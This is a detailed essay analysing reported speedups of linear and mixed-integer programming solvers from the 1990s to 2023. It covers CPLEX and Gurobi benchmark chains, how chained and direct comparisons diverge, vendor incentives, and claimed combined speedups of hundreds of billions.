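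In the early to mid-1990s, Rothberg and the computer maker SGI worked with CPLEX on a new barrier solver. Bixby reports that a better order for eliminating unknowns made it three to four times faster. The previous method repeatedly eliminated an unknown with few links to others. The new one, nested dissection, divided the unknowns into two groups and left the few that connected the groups until last. SGI's latest hardware made the solver another three to four times faster, and running on eight processors added a further factor of four to five. Altogether, it was about 40 times faster than OSL, IBM's competing software. When American Airlines and US Air evaluated their combined fleet for a possible merger, OSL took three to four hours and the new solver took five minutes. Most of that difference came from hardware and from using more processors.

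The mainframe program Whizard already had an effective presolve around 1980. Presolve is especially useful on large models because people usually generate them automatically from databases, which leaves in many unnecessary variables and constraints that someone writing a small model by hand would omit. Suppose a factory closes for a week, so the model limits its total output to zero. No product can have negative output, so presolve can set the factory's output of every product to zero and delete those variables. Some constraints then have no variables left, and others have only one, which makes them simple limits on that variable. Presolve can delete both kinds, which can allow further deletions.

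### Why the planning model gained thirteen times as much

The planning model's larger gain is most likely due to its size. With about 400,000 constraints, it could benefit much more than a typical model from techniques whose value grows with scale. The difference is clearest in the later years. According to Bixby and Rothberg, the planning model took 1.5 hours to solve with the 1997 release of CPLEX and 86.7 seconds with the 2002 release, a 62-fold speedup. The average speedup from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3-fold. The planning model's gain was about 27 times the average over almost the same years, which is more than enough to account for the gap.

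Very large models had little effect on the average, because a geometric mean gives every model equal weight and most of the models were much smaller. Bixby and Rothberg list 82 of their 680 models, apparently the largest ones. The smallest of these has 16,223 constraints, so the other 598 probably have fewer. Only 11 of the listed models have more than 500,000 constraints. If the 677-model comparison also included 11 such models, and they had not become any faster, the average would have been about 2.2 instead of 2.3.

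The time limit may also have lowered the average. CPLEX 1.0 needed 29.8 days to solve the planning model. A four-day limit would have ended that run early, and the recorded speedup would have been about 5,800 instead of 43,500. The limit would have had the same effect on any other model that an old release needed weeks to solve.

An average with equal weights is a fair estimate of the gain on a model picked at random from Bixby's collection. It is less informative about the gain for users with very large models, who stood to benefit most from faster software.

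### The standstill after 2004

LP software stopped improving at this pace soon after Bixby's update. In 2022 Bixby reported no significant algorithmic improvements between 2004 and about 2015, then a gain of about three times for simplex on large models. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* puts the LP gain over those years at about ninefold. Ending the measurement in 2004 therefore makes progress look faster than it would over a longer period. If the factor had still been 3,300 in 2015, the average doubling time since 1988 would have been 28 months instead of 16.

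The standstill became more serious because individual processors were no longer getting much faster, and manufacturers were adding cores to each chip instead. Bixby notes that barrier could make good use of several cores, but that attempts to run simplex in parallel had essentially failed. Crossover consists of simplex steps, so it limited how much barrier could gain from extra cores. If a run spends 90 seconds on barrier and 10 on crossover, nine cores can at best reduce the total to 20 seconds, 10 of them still spent on crossover.

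Many practitioners regarded LP as a solved problem by then, because solvers routinely handled models with several hundred thousand constraints and variables. Hard cases remained, especially inside MIPs. Bixby describes a scheduling model with 157,323 constraints and 182,812 variables whose first LP took 18 hours to solve. After 92 days the MIP solver had searched only 1,710 nodes, and its first integer solution had a gap of 3.7%. In 2012 Bixby estimated that difficult LPs kept about 2% of real-world MIPs from being solved. He wrote that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004, and warned that LP could again become a significant bottleneck.

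## Mixed-integer solvers tested version by version, 1991 to 2023

MIP software kept getting faster between 2004 and 2012, while Bixby saw essentially no improvement in the standard LP algorithms. The best-known measure of MIP progress, based on his late-2007 tests of old CPLEX releases, is an algorithmic speedup of about 30,000 between 1991 and 2007. Later extensions take the total into the millions. Yet a direct comparison of the oldest and newest releases, apparently from the same runs, gives a speedup of only 68. The gap comes almost entirely from how each calculation treats models that a solver failed to finish.

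### Twelve releases on identical machines

CPLEX first included a MIP solver in version 1.2. Bixby ran that version and eleven later ones, up to version 11, on all 1,892 models in his test set, with default settings and a limit of 30,000 seconds per run. These 22,704 runs could have taken almost 22 years on a single machine.

Bixby chose the models from a library of 2,791. According to his 2015 slides, he removed 559 "easy" models, 348 duplicates and 22 with very hard LPs. That leaves 1,862, although the slides give the total as 1,852 and his 2012 history gives 1,892. The discrepancy is too small to matter. Removing the easy models has a larger effect, because a model that the oldest release solves in a fraction of a second cannot show much of a speedup.

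Bixby then compared each release with the next on the models that at least one of the two had solved to optimality, counting a failure as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the eleven average speedups gives a chained speedup of 29,530.

| Step | Speedup | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 2.1 | 3.1 | 11% |
| CPLEX 2.1 to 3.0 (1994) | almost 5.5 | 17% |
| CPLEX 6.0 to 6.5 (1998) | over 10 | 22% |
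| The other eight steps together | about 170 | 50% |

The other eight steps average about 1.9 each, though CPLEX 6.0 brought little or no improvement.

Bixby credits the 1994 speedup to the dual simplex method, which had matured by then and which MIP solvers use throughout the search tree. The MIP speedup therefore includes some of the LP progress, and multiplying the LP and MIP speedups together would count that progress twice.

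### The backlog of 1998

The largest improvement came from ideas that were mostly decades old. According to Bixby, the commercial MIP solvers of the early 1970s combined branch and bound with good LP software and some simple heuristics. They worked well enough to dominate the market, and their basic methods hardly changed until the late 1990s. In that time they got faster only because machines and LP algorithms improved.

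Researchers meanwhile kept publishing better methods and showed that they worked in commercial software, but the vendors left their standard products unchanged. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cutting planes and presolve to IBM's MPSX/370 and solved real, seemingly intractable models with yes-or-no variables. In 1987 Van Roy and Wolsey did the same for more general models with SCICONIC, another commercial program.

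In CPLEX 6.5, the developers tried to implement as many of the neglected ideas as they could. The new generation of solvers, which Bixby dates from 1998, had nine families of cutting planes, a dozen heuristics to try at the root of the search tree, and a fast presolve that ran again at later nodes.

One of the presolve ideas on his list shows how a small change to a model can remove most of the search. Suppose a production line costs $300 to open and can make up to 10 units of each of three products. A modeller might write this as

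x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 30y,

where y is 1 if the line is open and 0 if it is closed. If the company needs 10 units of the first product and none of the others, the LP relaxation sets y to ⅓ and charges $100 for opening a third of a line. The true cost is $300, so the solver has to branch. But closing the line forces every product to zero, so presolve can add the separate limits x₁ ≤ 10y, x₂ ≤ 10y and x₃ ≤ 10y. Now 10 units of the first product require y = 1, and the relaxation gives the right cost immediately. The added limits rule out no whole-number plan. In a model with hundreds of such lines, they can raise the relaxation's cost estimate much closer to the truth, which lets the solver discard far more of the tree.

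Bixby considers this release a turning point. An ordinary user could, arguably for the first time, run a solver with its default settings and expect it to solve a significant share of difficult real-world models. He doubts any leading researcher would have thought this possible beforehand.

The jump dates from 1998 because that was when a vendor added known techniques to its commercial solver. Gomory's cuts were about forty years old by then. MINTO, a research program that Georgia Tech released around 1991, already used cutting planes systematically, although few people used it for applications. A chain that followed the best available solver in each year, commercial or not, might therefore show earlier gains and a smaller jump in 1998. The CPLEX chain is a better record of what customers could buy than of mathematicians' progress, for which it gives the wrong dates.

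### From 30,000 to 6.4 million

Bixby's comparison switches from CPLEX to Gurobi in 2009. He treated Gurobi 1.0 as equal to CPLEX 11 because it performed about as well in that year's public benchmarks, which Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University maintains. Bixby's 2015 slides list speedups of 2.4, 2.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.4 for successive Gurobi releases up to version 6.5, with a cumulative speedup of 38.6. Multiplying this by the earlier CPLEX speedup of 29,530 gives about 1.14 million since 1991, or a factor of 1.8 per year.

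The speedups between Gurobi versions are less certain than their decimal places imply. In 2012 Bixby put the total speedup from version 1.0 to 5.0 at a factor of 16.2, but by 2015 he put it at 12.8. The releases were the same, so the test models or the test method had presumably changed.

Bixby ended his slides with a choice between new software on a 1991 machine and 1991 software on a new machine, and said the first would be about 400 times faster. Dividing the software speedup of 1.14 million by 400 implies that machines had become about 2,850 times faster, so algorithms account for 64% of the combined speedup on a log scale. He does not appear to have run either combination. His figure of 400 follows from the chain of version comparisons and an estimate of hardware progress, so it is no more reliable than they are.

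*MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) extended the chain of CPLEX tests, reporting an algorithmic speedup of 55,000 from CPLEX 1.2 to 12.2 on 1,852 models. It put the total speedup, including better machines, at "something like 100 million", which implies a hardware factor of about 1,800. Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT later combined figures from the same line of tests with a much larger hardware factor to reach a speedup of 200 billion.

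The latest total speedup is a factor of 6,424,478, for 1991 to 2023. Grötschel showed it in his September 2024 lecture, on a chart from a talk Bixby had given in Munich ten days earlier, and rounded it up to 6.5 million. From 2015 to 2023, the total grew by a factor of about 5.6, doubling every 38 months, compared with every 14 months until 2015. The 2024 chart may include revised figures for older releases, which would change the exact rate, but revisions alone are unlikely to explain such a large slowdown.

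### The direct comparison

Andrea Lodi of the University of Bologna compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11. He found a geometric mean speedup of a factor of 67.9 over 1,734 models, according to *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*. He also found that, on the same hardware, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of 1,852 models within 30,000 seconds, while CPLEX 11 solved 67.1%.

The two releases, the time limit and the total of 1,852 models match Bixby's slides, so Lodi almost certainly analysed the same runs. Yet the chained speedup is 435 times as large as Lodi's direct one.

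This difference is large enough to reverse the comparison with hardware. Over 16 years, the popular version of Moore's law gives a speedup of about 1,600. The chained speedup of 29,530 (a doubling every 13 months) is well above that, but the direct speedup of 67.9 (a doubling every 32 months) is well below it. On a log scale, algorithms account for 58% of the combined speedup from algorithms and hardware if the chained figure is right, and 36% if the direct figure is.

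The rise in the share of models solved is the most reliable result of these tests, because it does not depend on any average or on the time recorded for unsolved models. The 1991 release solved about 280 models, and the 2007 release solved about 1,240. Converting this rise into a speedup would require knowing how long the 1991 release would have needed to solve the other 960.

### How a chain can exceed the direct speedup

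A small example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a tester runs three versions of a solver on two models, with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Model 2 | unsolved | unsolved | 10 seconds |

Under Bixby's rule, the comparison of A with B leaves out model 2, because neither version solved it. Model 1 became ten times faster, so the average speedup is 10. The comparison of B with C includes both models. Model 1 did not improve, and model 2 had a speedup of 1,000 / 10 = 100, so the geometric mean is √(1 × 100) = 10. The chained speedup is 10 × 10 = 100.

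The direct comparison of A with C also includes both models. The speedup is 10 on model 1 and 100 on model 2, so the geometric mean is √(10 × 100), or about 32.

The chained speedup exceeds the direct one here because model 2 is missing from the first step and present in the second, not because of the time limit alone. If the tester had kept model 2 in the comparison of A with B and recorded 1,000 seconds for both versions, its ratio would have been 1. The average for that step would have been √(10 × 1), or about 3.2, and the chained speedup 3.2 × 10 = 32, the same as the direct one. The two speedups always agree when the set of models stays the same, because each intermediate version's times appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancel.

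Neither 100 nor 32 is necessarily the true average. That depends on how long version A would have taken on model 2 without a limit:

| Version A's true time on model 2 | True average speedup, A to C |
|---|---|
| 2,000 seconds | 45 |
| 10,000 seconds | 100 |
| 1,000,000 seconds | 1,000 |

The direct speedup of 32 is a lower bound, since version A needed at least 1,000 seconds. The chained speedup of 100 is too high if model 2 gained little between A and B, because it then includes an improvement that happened only on model 1. It is too low if version B would have needed weeks for model 2, because that run is counted as 1,000 seconds, the time limit.

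Both errors must be present in the CPLEX chain, on a much larger scale. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of the models, so the earliest steps must rest on this easier minority. Multiplying those steps into the total assumes that the harder models gained as much during the same years. A hard model joins the comparison at the release that first solves it, often with a large speedup, but the average does not count any earlier releases that made no progress on it. The opposite error arises because every newly solved model enters with an old time of 30,000 seconds, when the true time may have been years.

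Lodi's average has the opposite weakness. If his 1,734 models come from the same collection, they must include hundreds that neither release solved, because CPLEX 11 solved only about 1,240 of the collection's 1,852. If he recorded 30,000 seconds for both releases on those models, each counts as a speedup of 1. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 360 or more. The remaining gap between 360 and 29,530 comes mainly from changes in the set of models from step to step.

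A direct test with this time limit could hardly have confirmed the chained speedup of 29,530, even if that figure were exactly right. The average ratio could reach 29,530 only if the old release failed on practically every model and the new one solved each in about a second. The chained figure is an extrapolation to running times that nobody has observed. Extrapolating is acceptable, since the only alternative is to wait years for old software to finish, but the result should not be read as a measurement, unlike the planning model's 43,500.

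Hernandez and Brown are therefore right that the time limit makes the measured gain conservative in Lodi's direct comparison, but this is not necessarily true of the chain. In a chain, the limit also determines which models are missing from each step, which can raise the total.

They also wrongly describe the measure as the total time spent on all the models. CPLEX 11 failed on about a third of the models, so its total time was at least a third of the maximum possible for any release. No older release's total time could therefore have been more than about three times as long.

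### Smaller figures from other direct tests

*Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* reports two direct comparisons over shorter periods. In one, published in 2004, Bixby and colleagues compared CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, with CPLEX 8.0, from 2002. The geometric mean speedup was about 12 on 758 models, and the average speedup was 528 on models that had taken the older release more than 27 hours. This period includes the 1998 release, which alone accounts for a factor of over 10 in the chain.

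The figure of 528 probably overstates the gain on hard models because of how the testers selected them. MIP solving times are erratic, since a trivial change can send the search into a different part of the tree. Suppose two equally good solvers each take either 10 or 1,000 seconds on any model, at random. If a tester keeps only the models on which the old solver took 1,000 seconds, the new one will take 10 seconds on about half of them and 1,000 on the rest. The geometric mean speedup will be 10, although neither solver is better. Keeping only the models on which the *new* solver was slow would make the old one look ten times faster. Luck on this scale could not produce a speedup of 528, so the hard models surely gained much more than the average.

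Achterberg and Wunderling (2013), in *Mixed Integer Programming*, continued this study, aiming in part for an "unbiased way to analyze benchmark results". They compared CPLEX 8.0 with CPLEX 12.5, from 2012, on 2,928 models. The geometric mean speedup was only a factor of 4.71 in ten years, which means speed doubled about every four and a half years. On the models that had been challenging for version 8.0, the speedup was a factor of 78.6.

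The 10,000-second limit lowered the measured average speedup, because the old release hit it on 732 models and the new one on only 87. The new release therefore solved at least 645 models within the limit that the old one did not. By a rough calculation, the overall speedup would have been about 7.8 if the old release had needed ten times the limit on each of those models, and about 13 if it had needed a hundred times the limit. The true average is therefore higher than 4.71, but these models make up only 22% of the set, so even very long true times raise it slowly. Most of the other models were already solvable in 2002 and left less room for improvement.

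Gurobi publishes a direct total for its own solver, which can be used to check the later part of the chain. The company's benchmark page for version 13.0 lists a speedup of 92 since version 1.1. The chain implies a larger speedup over a shorter period, because if its CPLEX part is still 29,530, the Gurobi part up to 2023 must be about 218.

The company's way of testing should have favoured a high number. It started with 9,423 models and discarded 960 because versions gave inconsistent answers and 2,641 because no version could solve them. It then calculated the speedup only on the 3,517 models in the bracket of over 100 seconds. It also counted every failure as ten times the 10,000-second limit, which raises the measured speedup when old versions fail more often. Even so, the direct total is less than half the chained one. The two figures come from different collections and releases, so the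 comparison is loose, but the gap is in the same direction as in the CPLEX test. It is also much smaller, perhaps because Gurobi 1.0 could already solve a large share of the models that people had collected.

An earlier edition of Gurobi's page gave a 91-fold total speedup since version 1.1, measured on 8,273 models. The total hardly changed between the two editions, even though each new release is supposed to be faster than the last. The most likely reason is that the company added more than a thousand models to the test set in between, which changed the average.

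### Who ran the tests

Almost everyone who produced these numbers had a solver to sell. Hernandez and Brown attribute Bixby's incentive to show a large gain to his position as CEO of Gurobi. This slightly simplifies his incentive, because Gurobi did not yet exist when he ran the CPLEX test, and by the time he published the results in 2012, most of the gain he reported belonged to CPLEX, then a rival product.

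But Bixby and his two co-founders had built much of that rival, and their new company needed customers who believed in MIP. By Bixby's account, the solvers of the 1970s had raised "totally unrealistic expectations" of a technology that was still primitive. A manager who had tried MIP in 1990 and given up would have good reason to try again after hearing that the software alone was 30,000 times faster. Every vendor had the same interest in showing that solvers had improved. Achterberg and Wunderling both worked on CPLEX at IBM, and their modest overall average of 4.71 is more credible because a larger figure would have been better for sales.

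Academics as well as solver vendors published the chained figure. *MIPLIB 2010* reports the total of 55,000 without mentioning that a direct comparison gives far less. Its many authors included Lodi and other academics, along with employees of IBM, Gurobi and FICO, the owner of Xpress.

Tuning is a more serious problem than the choice of average, because it would affect any average. Koch and colleagues warn that practitioners tend to experiment with models they can already solve, so developers end up tuning their solvers to those models. They tried to counteract this by including many models in MIPLIB 2010 that no solver could yet handle, and 134 of its 361 models were still unsolved when they published.

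Public collections also let researchers check progress without relying on a vendor's private library. When an earlier version, MIPLIB 2003, came out, 22 of its 60 models were easy, meaning a good solver on an ordinary PC could finish them within an hour. Of the rest, 3 were hard and 35 were open, with no known optimal solution. By the end of 2010, 41 were easy, 15 were hard and 4 were open. These gains partly reflect faster computers and, for some of the hard models, specialized methods, so they cannot confirm any particular speedup. They do show real progress, including on models that no one could solve a few years earlier.

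Mittelmann's benchmarks were the closest thing to a neutral comparison of the solvers. He has run them since about 1998, and they supplied the link between CPLEX and Gurobi in the chain. The three main commercial solvers are no longer part of them. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2025, slides) mentions the "elimination of CPLEX, XPRESS, and Gurobi" from his benchmark page, and in a benchmark of nonlinear problems the columns for Gurobi and Xpress are blank, with the note "publication suppressed".

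Mittelmann's recent results also show why an independent tester is useful. On the MIPLIB benchmark, COPT took 14% longer than OptVerse. When he randomly reordered the constraints and variables of every model, which doesn't change the problems themselves, OptVerse took 35% longer than COPT. The reversal could be due to chance, or OptVerse could have been tuned to the original order. Mittelmann lists over-tuning, possibly with machine learning, among the threats to his benchmarks.

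In 2009 Bixby could use Mittelmann's results to show that his new solver, Gurobi, matched CPLEX 11, but no comparable outside test now covers Gurobi's recent releases. The chained speedup grew from 1.1 million to 6.4 million, mostly after 2015, according to Gurobi's own measurements.

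## Bertsimas's combined speedup of 200 billion

The largest well-known totals for MIP progress come from Dimitris Bertsimas. The first was 200 billion. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, calculated it from three numbers:

- 29,000 for CPLEX from 1991 to 2007, the chained speedup from Bixby's tests
- 20 for Gurobi from 2009 to 2013
- 320,000 for hardware from 1993 to 2013.

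Multiplying the two software speedups gives 580,000. Multiplying that by the hardware speedup of 320,000 gives about 186 billion, which Bertsimas and his coauthors rounded up to 200 billion. With a speedup of 186 billion, a model that once took 5,900 years to solve would take one second. On a log scale, algorithms account for 51% of the total and hardware for 49%.

For the software factors, they cited Bixby's 2012 history and a talk by George Nemhauser of Georgia Tech. In the talk, *Integer Programming Global Impact*, Nemhauser (2013) listed speedups of 29,530 for CPLEX and 20.5 for Gurobi, which multiply to about 605,000, but he gave the combined speedup as 256,000. His examples of solving times fit the smaller total, so he had probably calculated them with an earlier CPLEX factor of about 12,500. He also assumed what he called a modest hardware speedup of 1,000. Using his hardware figure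 as well would have given a total of 256 million, or about 600 million with the software factors multiplied correctly.

### From 200 billion to 2.2 trillion

Bertsimas and his co-authors raised the total several times. The 2016 figures below are from a revision of *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (Mazumder and Radchenko, 2015), and the 2020 figures are from the slides for *Develop More Accurate Machine Learning Models with MIP* (Bertsimas and Zhuo, 2020).

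| Year | Software | Hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 580,000 | 320,000 | 200 billion |
| 2016 | 780,000 | 570,000 | 450 billion |
| 2017 | 1.4 million (inferred) | 570,000 (inferred) | 800 billion |
| 2020 | 1.7 million | 1.6 million | 2.2 trillion |

The 2020 factors actually multiply to 2.7 trillion. Bertsimas and Zhuo probably updated the software factor and forgot to update the total. They illustrate the software speedup as 16 days, or about 1.4 million seconds, cut to less than a second. A software factor of 1.4 million gives 2.2 trillion with the new hardware factor and 800 billion with the old one, so the table uses 1.4 million as the software factor for 2017.

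If so, the software factor behind the published total grew 2.4-fold between 2015 and 2020, and the hardware factor grew fivefold. More than half of the hardware increase, on a log scale, came from the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight, which replaced Tianhe-2 as the fastest in the world in 2016 and was nearly three times as fast. This almost tripled the supposed speedup of MIP, although the computers people ran their solvers on were no faster than before.

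In his 2019 talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann gave the historic MIP speedup as one trillion. That figure is between Bertsimas's totals for 2017 and 2020, and probably derives from them.

### The supercomputer measure of hardware

The hardware factor is the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer at the end of the period divided by the speed of the fastest one in 1993. Both speeds come from the Top500 list, which ranks machines by how many arithmetic operations they perform per second while solving one huge system of equations.

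The ratio is not a fair index of hardware progress, because ordinary computers did not improve as fast as these machines. If they had, the ratio would be useful even if nobody had run CPLEX on the machines themselves. The popular version of Moore's law gives a factor of about 10,000 over 20 years, and supercomputers exceeded that by a factor of more than 30, mainly by adding processors. The fastest machine of 1993 had 1,024 processors, and Sunway TaihuLight had about 10.6 million cores. The factor of 1.6 million in the 2020 slides is therefore the product of an increase of about 10,400 times in the number of processors and only about 150 times in the speed of each.

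Branch and bound can use some extra processors, because different branches of the tree are separate problems. But it can't start on a branch until it has solved the node above. The workshop example took five LPs. With unlimited processors, the solver would still need three rounds, one for the original LP, one for the two branches on y and one for the two branches on x, so it would finish at most 1.7 times faster. Larger trees have more branches to solve at once, but the first LP remains a bottleneck, as crossover is for the barrier method. Processors also waste some work on branches that a better plan, found a moment later, would have ruled out.

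Solvers normally run on far smaller machines. When Gurobi released version 4.5, it advertised its lead over its rivals on 1, 4 and 12 cores, and Bertsimas and colleagues ran their own experiments on an eight-core server and a sixteen-core workstation. The Top500 test also overstates how fast hardware runs a solver. Its matrix has hardly any zeros, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, while a solver works with matrices that are nearly all zeros and spends much of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory.

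Replacing the hardware factor of 320,000 with Nemhauser's 1,000 reduces the total speedup from 186 billion to 580 million and raises algorithms' share, on a log scale, from 51% to 66%. A factor of 1,000 may be a little low, since Bixby's comparison of old and new machines implied about 2,850 for a similar period. That would put the total at 1.7 billion and algorithms' share at 63%. But researchers later timed solvers on old and new computers and measured only a twentyfold gain from hardware between 2001 and 2020.

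The software factor is just as uncertain. Lodi's direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 releases of CPLEX gave 67.9 where the chain gives 29,000. Combining it with the factor of 20 for Gurobi gives a software speedup of about 1,360, which changes the result as much as replacing the hardware factor does:

| Software speedup | Hardware speedup | Total | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 | 320,000 | 186 billion | 51% |
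| 580,000 | 1,000 | 580 million | 66% |
| 1,360 | 320,000 | 435 million | 36% |
| 1,360 | 1,000 | 1.4 million | 51% |

The roughly even split in the original figure is therefore weak evidence, because the same split appears when both factors are hundreds of times smaller. The time limit makes the direct figure a lower bound, so the bottom row understates the speedup. The top row combines a software factor that may be too high with a hardware factor that is certainly too high for a solver on one machine.

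### The argument the figure was meant to support

Bertsimas and colleagues wanted to change statisticians' minds about exact methods, and used best subset selection as their test case. Suppose a hospital has 100 measurements for each patient and wants to predict the length of stay from only 10 of them. The best subset is the 10 that give the smallest squared error on the hospital's data, out of about 17 trillion possible sets.

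Most statisticians considered this problem intractable except at small sizes. The standard exact program, an R package called leaps, could handle up to about 30 variables. For larger problems, people used substitutes such as the lasso, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients. The lasso is fast and sets many coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the ones it keeps. When variables are strongly correlated, it tends to keep too many.

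According to Bertsimas and colleagues, statisticians concluded in the 1970s and 1980s that MIP was impractical for their problems. Bertsimas's group considered that judgement correct at the time but no longer justified, because solvers and computers had improved so much since.

The combined speedup of 200 billion, or about 186 billion before rounding, is only about 37 doublings. Each additional variable doubles the work of a program that checks every possible subset, so a program that could handle 30 variables before the speedup could handle about 67 after it. The leaps package avoids checking every subset, so this calculation doesn't apply to it exactly, but it shows that raw speed alone could not take the problem to hundreds of variables. The disputed hardware factor makes little difference, since a factor of 1,000 instead of 320,000 would lower the limit by only about eight variables.

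To reach hundreds of variables, a solver has to discard nearly all the subsets unexamined. The MIP formulation has a yes-or-no variable z for each measurement, and the z's may add up to at most k, the permitted number of measurements. If β is a measurement's coefficient in the prediction formula, the constraint

−Mz ≤ β ≤ Mz

forces β to be zero when z is zero. M is a number at least as large as any coefficient in the best solution. A large M weakens the relaxation, just as the loose limit on the production line did. If M is 100 and a coefficient is 2, z = 0.02 is enough to allow it, so a limit of 5 measurements lets in 250 of that size. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore put a lot of effort into calculating tight limits from the data before the search began.

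Squared error also makes the objective quadratic, while the speedups of 29,000 and 20 are for linear models. Bertsimas and colleagues assert that the speedups for quadratic models are "similar", but they give no measurements and acknowledge elsewhere that solvers handle linear models better. Mazumder and Radchenko called the linear methods much more mature. They replaced the squared error with a linear criterion, and their version was often hundreds of times faster at finding an optimal answer and proving it optimal. This casts doubt on the assumption of similar speedups but doesn't disprove it, because it compares two problems at one date rather than progress over time.

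### What they solved, and what the heuristic contributed

Bertsimas and colleagues found provably optimal subsets in minutes for problems with thousands of observations and hundreds of variables. For problems with 50 or 100 observations and 1,000 or 2,000 variables, they found near-optimal subsets in minutes but needed hours for a proof.

Proving that a subset was the best took most of the time, even on small problems. On a diabetes data set with 350 patients and 64 variables, Gurobi found the best subsets of six and seven variables within seconds, then took 10 to 20 minutes to prove they were the best. In some of the hardest cases, the researchers added constraints that confined the search to the neighbourhood of a good solution. The resulting proof covers only that neighbourhood, so a better subset could exist outside it.

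The researchers combined Gurobi with a heuristic of their own, which supplied its starting solution. The heuristic begins with random coefficients and adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. It then keeps the k largest, sets the others to zero and repeats both steps until the solution settles. Finally, it recalculates the coefficients of the variables it has kept. The researchers ran the heuristic from 50 random starting points and passed the best result to Gurobi.

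They also tested the heuristic and Gurobi separately, giving each Gurobi run 500 seconds. The percentages show how far the squared error exceeded that of the best solution found by any of the three approaches.

| | Heuristic alone | Gurobi alone | Gurobi with heuristic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 variables, 4 tests | 13–19% worse, in 1 second | 0–0.4% worse | best, in 2–346 seconds |
| 2,000 variables, 10 tests | 16–132% worse, in 37–46 seconds | 28–218% worse | best, in 66–296 seconds |

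With 64 variables, Gurobi alone came very close to the best solution, so general solver progress had already taken the problem well past the old limit of 30 variables. With 2,000 variables, Gurobi alone did badly. In five of the ten tests, its solution after 500 seconds was worse than the one the heuristic had found in about 40 seconds. Neither Gurobi nor the heuristic was good enough alone. The 580,000 figure does not include the heuristic because it is not part of any CPLEX or Gurobi release.

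In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), the statisticians Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani used the same approach and agreed with the main claim, that problems with hundreds or even thousands of variables were now within reach. They also reported Mazumder's experience that Gurobi often finds a solution within three minutes but usually needs more than an hour to prove it optimal. Even three minutes may be long for statisticians who have to solve the problem for many subset sizes and data sets. *COMBSS* (2022), which proposes a faster alternative, describes the Gurobi approach as still slow in practice.

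### Defending the figure

The best argument for the supercomputer factor is that statisticians rarely need just one optimal subset. They try many subset sizes and repeat the analysis on different samples. These runs are independent, so a thousand processors can complete about a thousand times as many in the same time. Counting processors is legitimate for that kind of work, but the factor should then reflect what a given budget can buy, and the world's fastest supercomputers also became larger and more expensive. Bertsimas and colleagues also illustrated their total with a single model rather than many independent runs. In the later slides, that model would have taken 71,000 years and now takes less than a second.

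A simpler defence is that a much smaller speedup would support their argument. A speedup of 580 million would cut an 18-year computation to one second, which is reason enough to re-examine a judgement from the 1980s. Even the lowest total in the table above, 1.4 million, would cut 16 days to a second. The experiments on best subset selection are better evidence than any of these totals because they test the problem that statisticians had dismissed.

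None of those experiments used a solver from 1991, so they can't show how much of the improvement on this problem came from better solvers. Later work suggests that reformulating the problem can matter more than improving the solver. In their 2020 slides, Bertsimas and Zhuo list 61.5 seconds for an exact method to choose 10 of 200,000 variables, using 10,000 observations. By Bertsimas's figures, Gurobi had become only about three times faster since 2013. Most of the advance came from a new cutting-plane method, an added penalty on large coefficients and much more data, which makes the right variables easier to identify. Bertsimas and Zhuo concede that with few observations, the method is still slow and the optimal subset is not the true one.

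## Old and new solvers compared on the same machine, 2001 to 2020

Bixby estimated how much faster computers had become, and Bertsimas took his hardware factor from supercomputers. There is no sign that either of them timed the same solver on an old computer and a new one. Thorsten Koch of the Zuse Institute Berlin did this with three colleagues, Timo Berthold, Jaap Pedersen and Charlie Vanaret. They also ran solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern PC. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* gives these results:

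| | Algorithms | Hardware | Total | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 9 | 20 | 180 | 42% |
| MIP | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 57% |

At these rates, software speed doubled every 6.3 years for LP and every 3.5 years for MIP, while hardware speed doubled every 4.6 years. In Bixby's chain of comparisons, MIP software speed doubled about every 14 months until 2015. The two MIP figures cover different periods and come from different methods. The factor of 50 comes from a direct comparison and covers only the models that the old solvers could finish within a day, fewer than a third of the MIPs in the test.

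### Two virtual best solvers

Most earlier studies followed a single product, usually CPLEX. Koch's team instead compared two virtual best solvers, which are hypothetical solvers whose time on each model is that of the fastest real solver.

| | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| LP and MIP | CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) | CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020), Xpress 8.11 (2020) |
| LP only | MOSEK 3.2 (2003) | MOSEK 8.1 (2017), COPT 1.4 (2020) |

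The team chose this approach because someone with a model to solve can use whichever solver handles it best. When the MIPLIB 2010 collection came out, each of its benchmark models could be solved within an hour by at least one of the three main commercial solvers, but it took years before any single solver could solve them all that quickly. The approach also avoids ranking the vendors, which was convenient because Berthold worked for one of them, FICO.

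Like Bixby's choice of the best of three LP methods, the virtual solver has the drawback that it can improve just because there are more solvers to choose from. The researchers note that for LP, a given method in a given solver often did not get faster, although the fastest choice in 2020 beat the fastest choice in 2001. For MIP, the old virtual solver had two runs to choose from on each model, while the new one had six, because the team ran each of the three solvers with one thread and with up to eight. Suppose every run takes either 10 or 1,000 seconds, at random. The best of two runs is slow on a quarter of the models, and the best of six on only one in 64. The geometric means are about 32 and 11 seconds, so the new virtual solver looks three times faster although no solver has improved. Real runs are less erratic and not independent, so the true effect of having more runs is surely smaller,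 but it still raises the factor of 50. Any gain from the extra threads raises it too, since the old MIP solvers could use only one.

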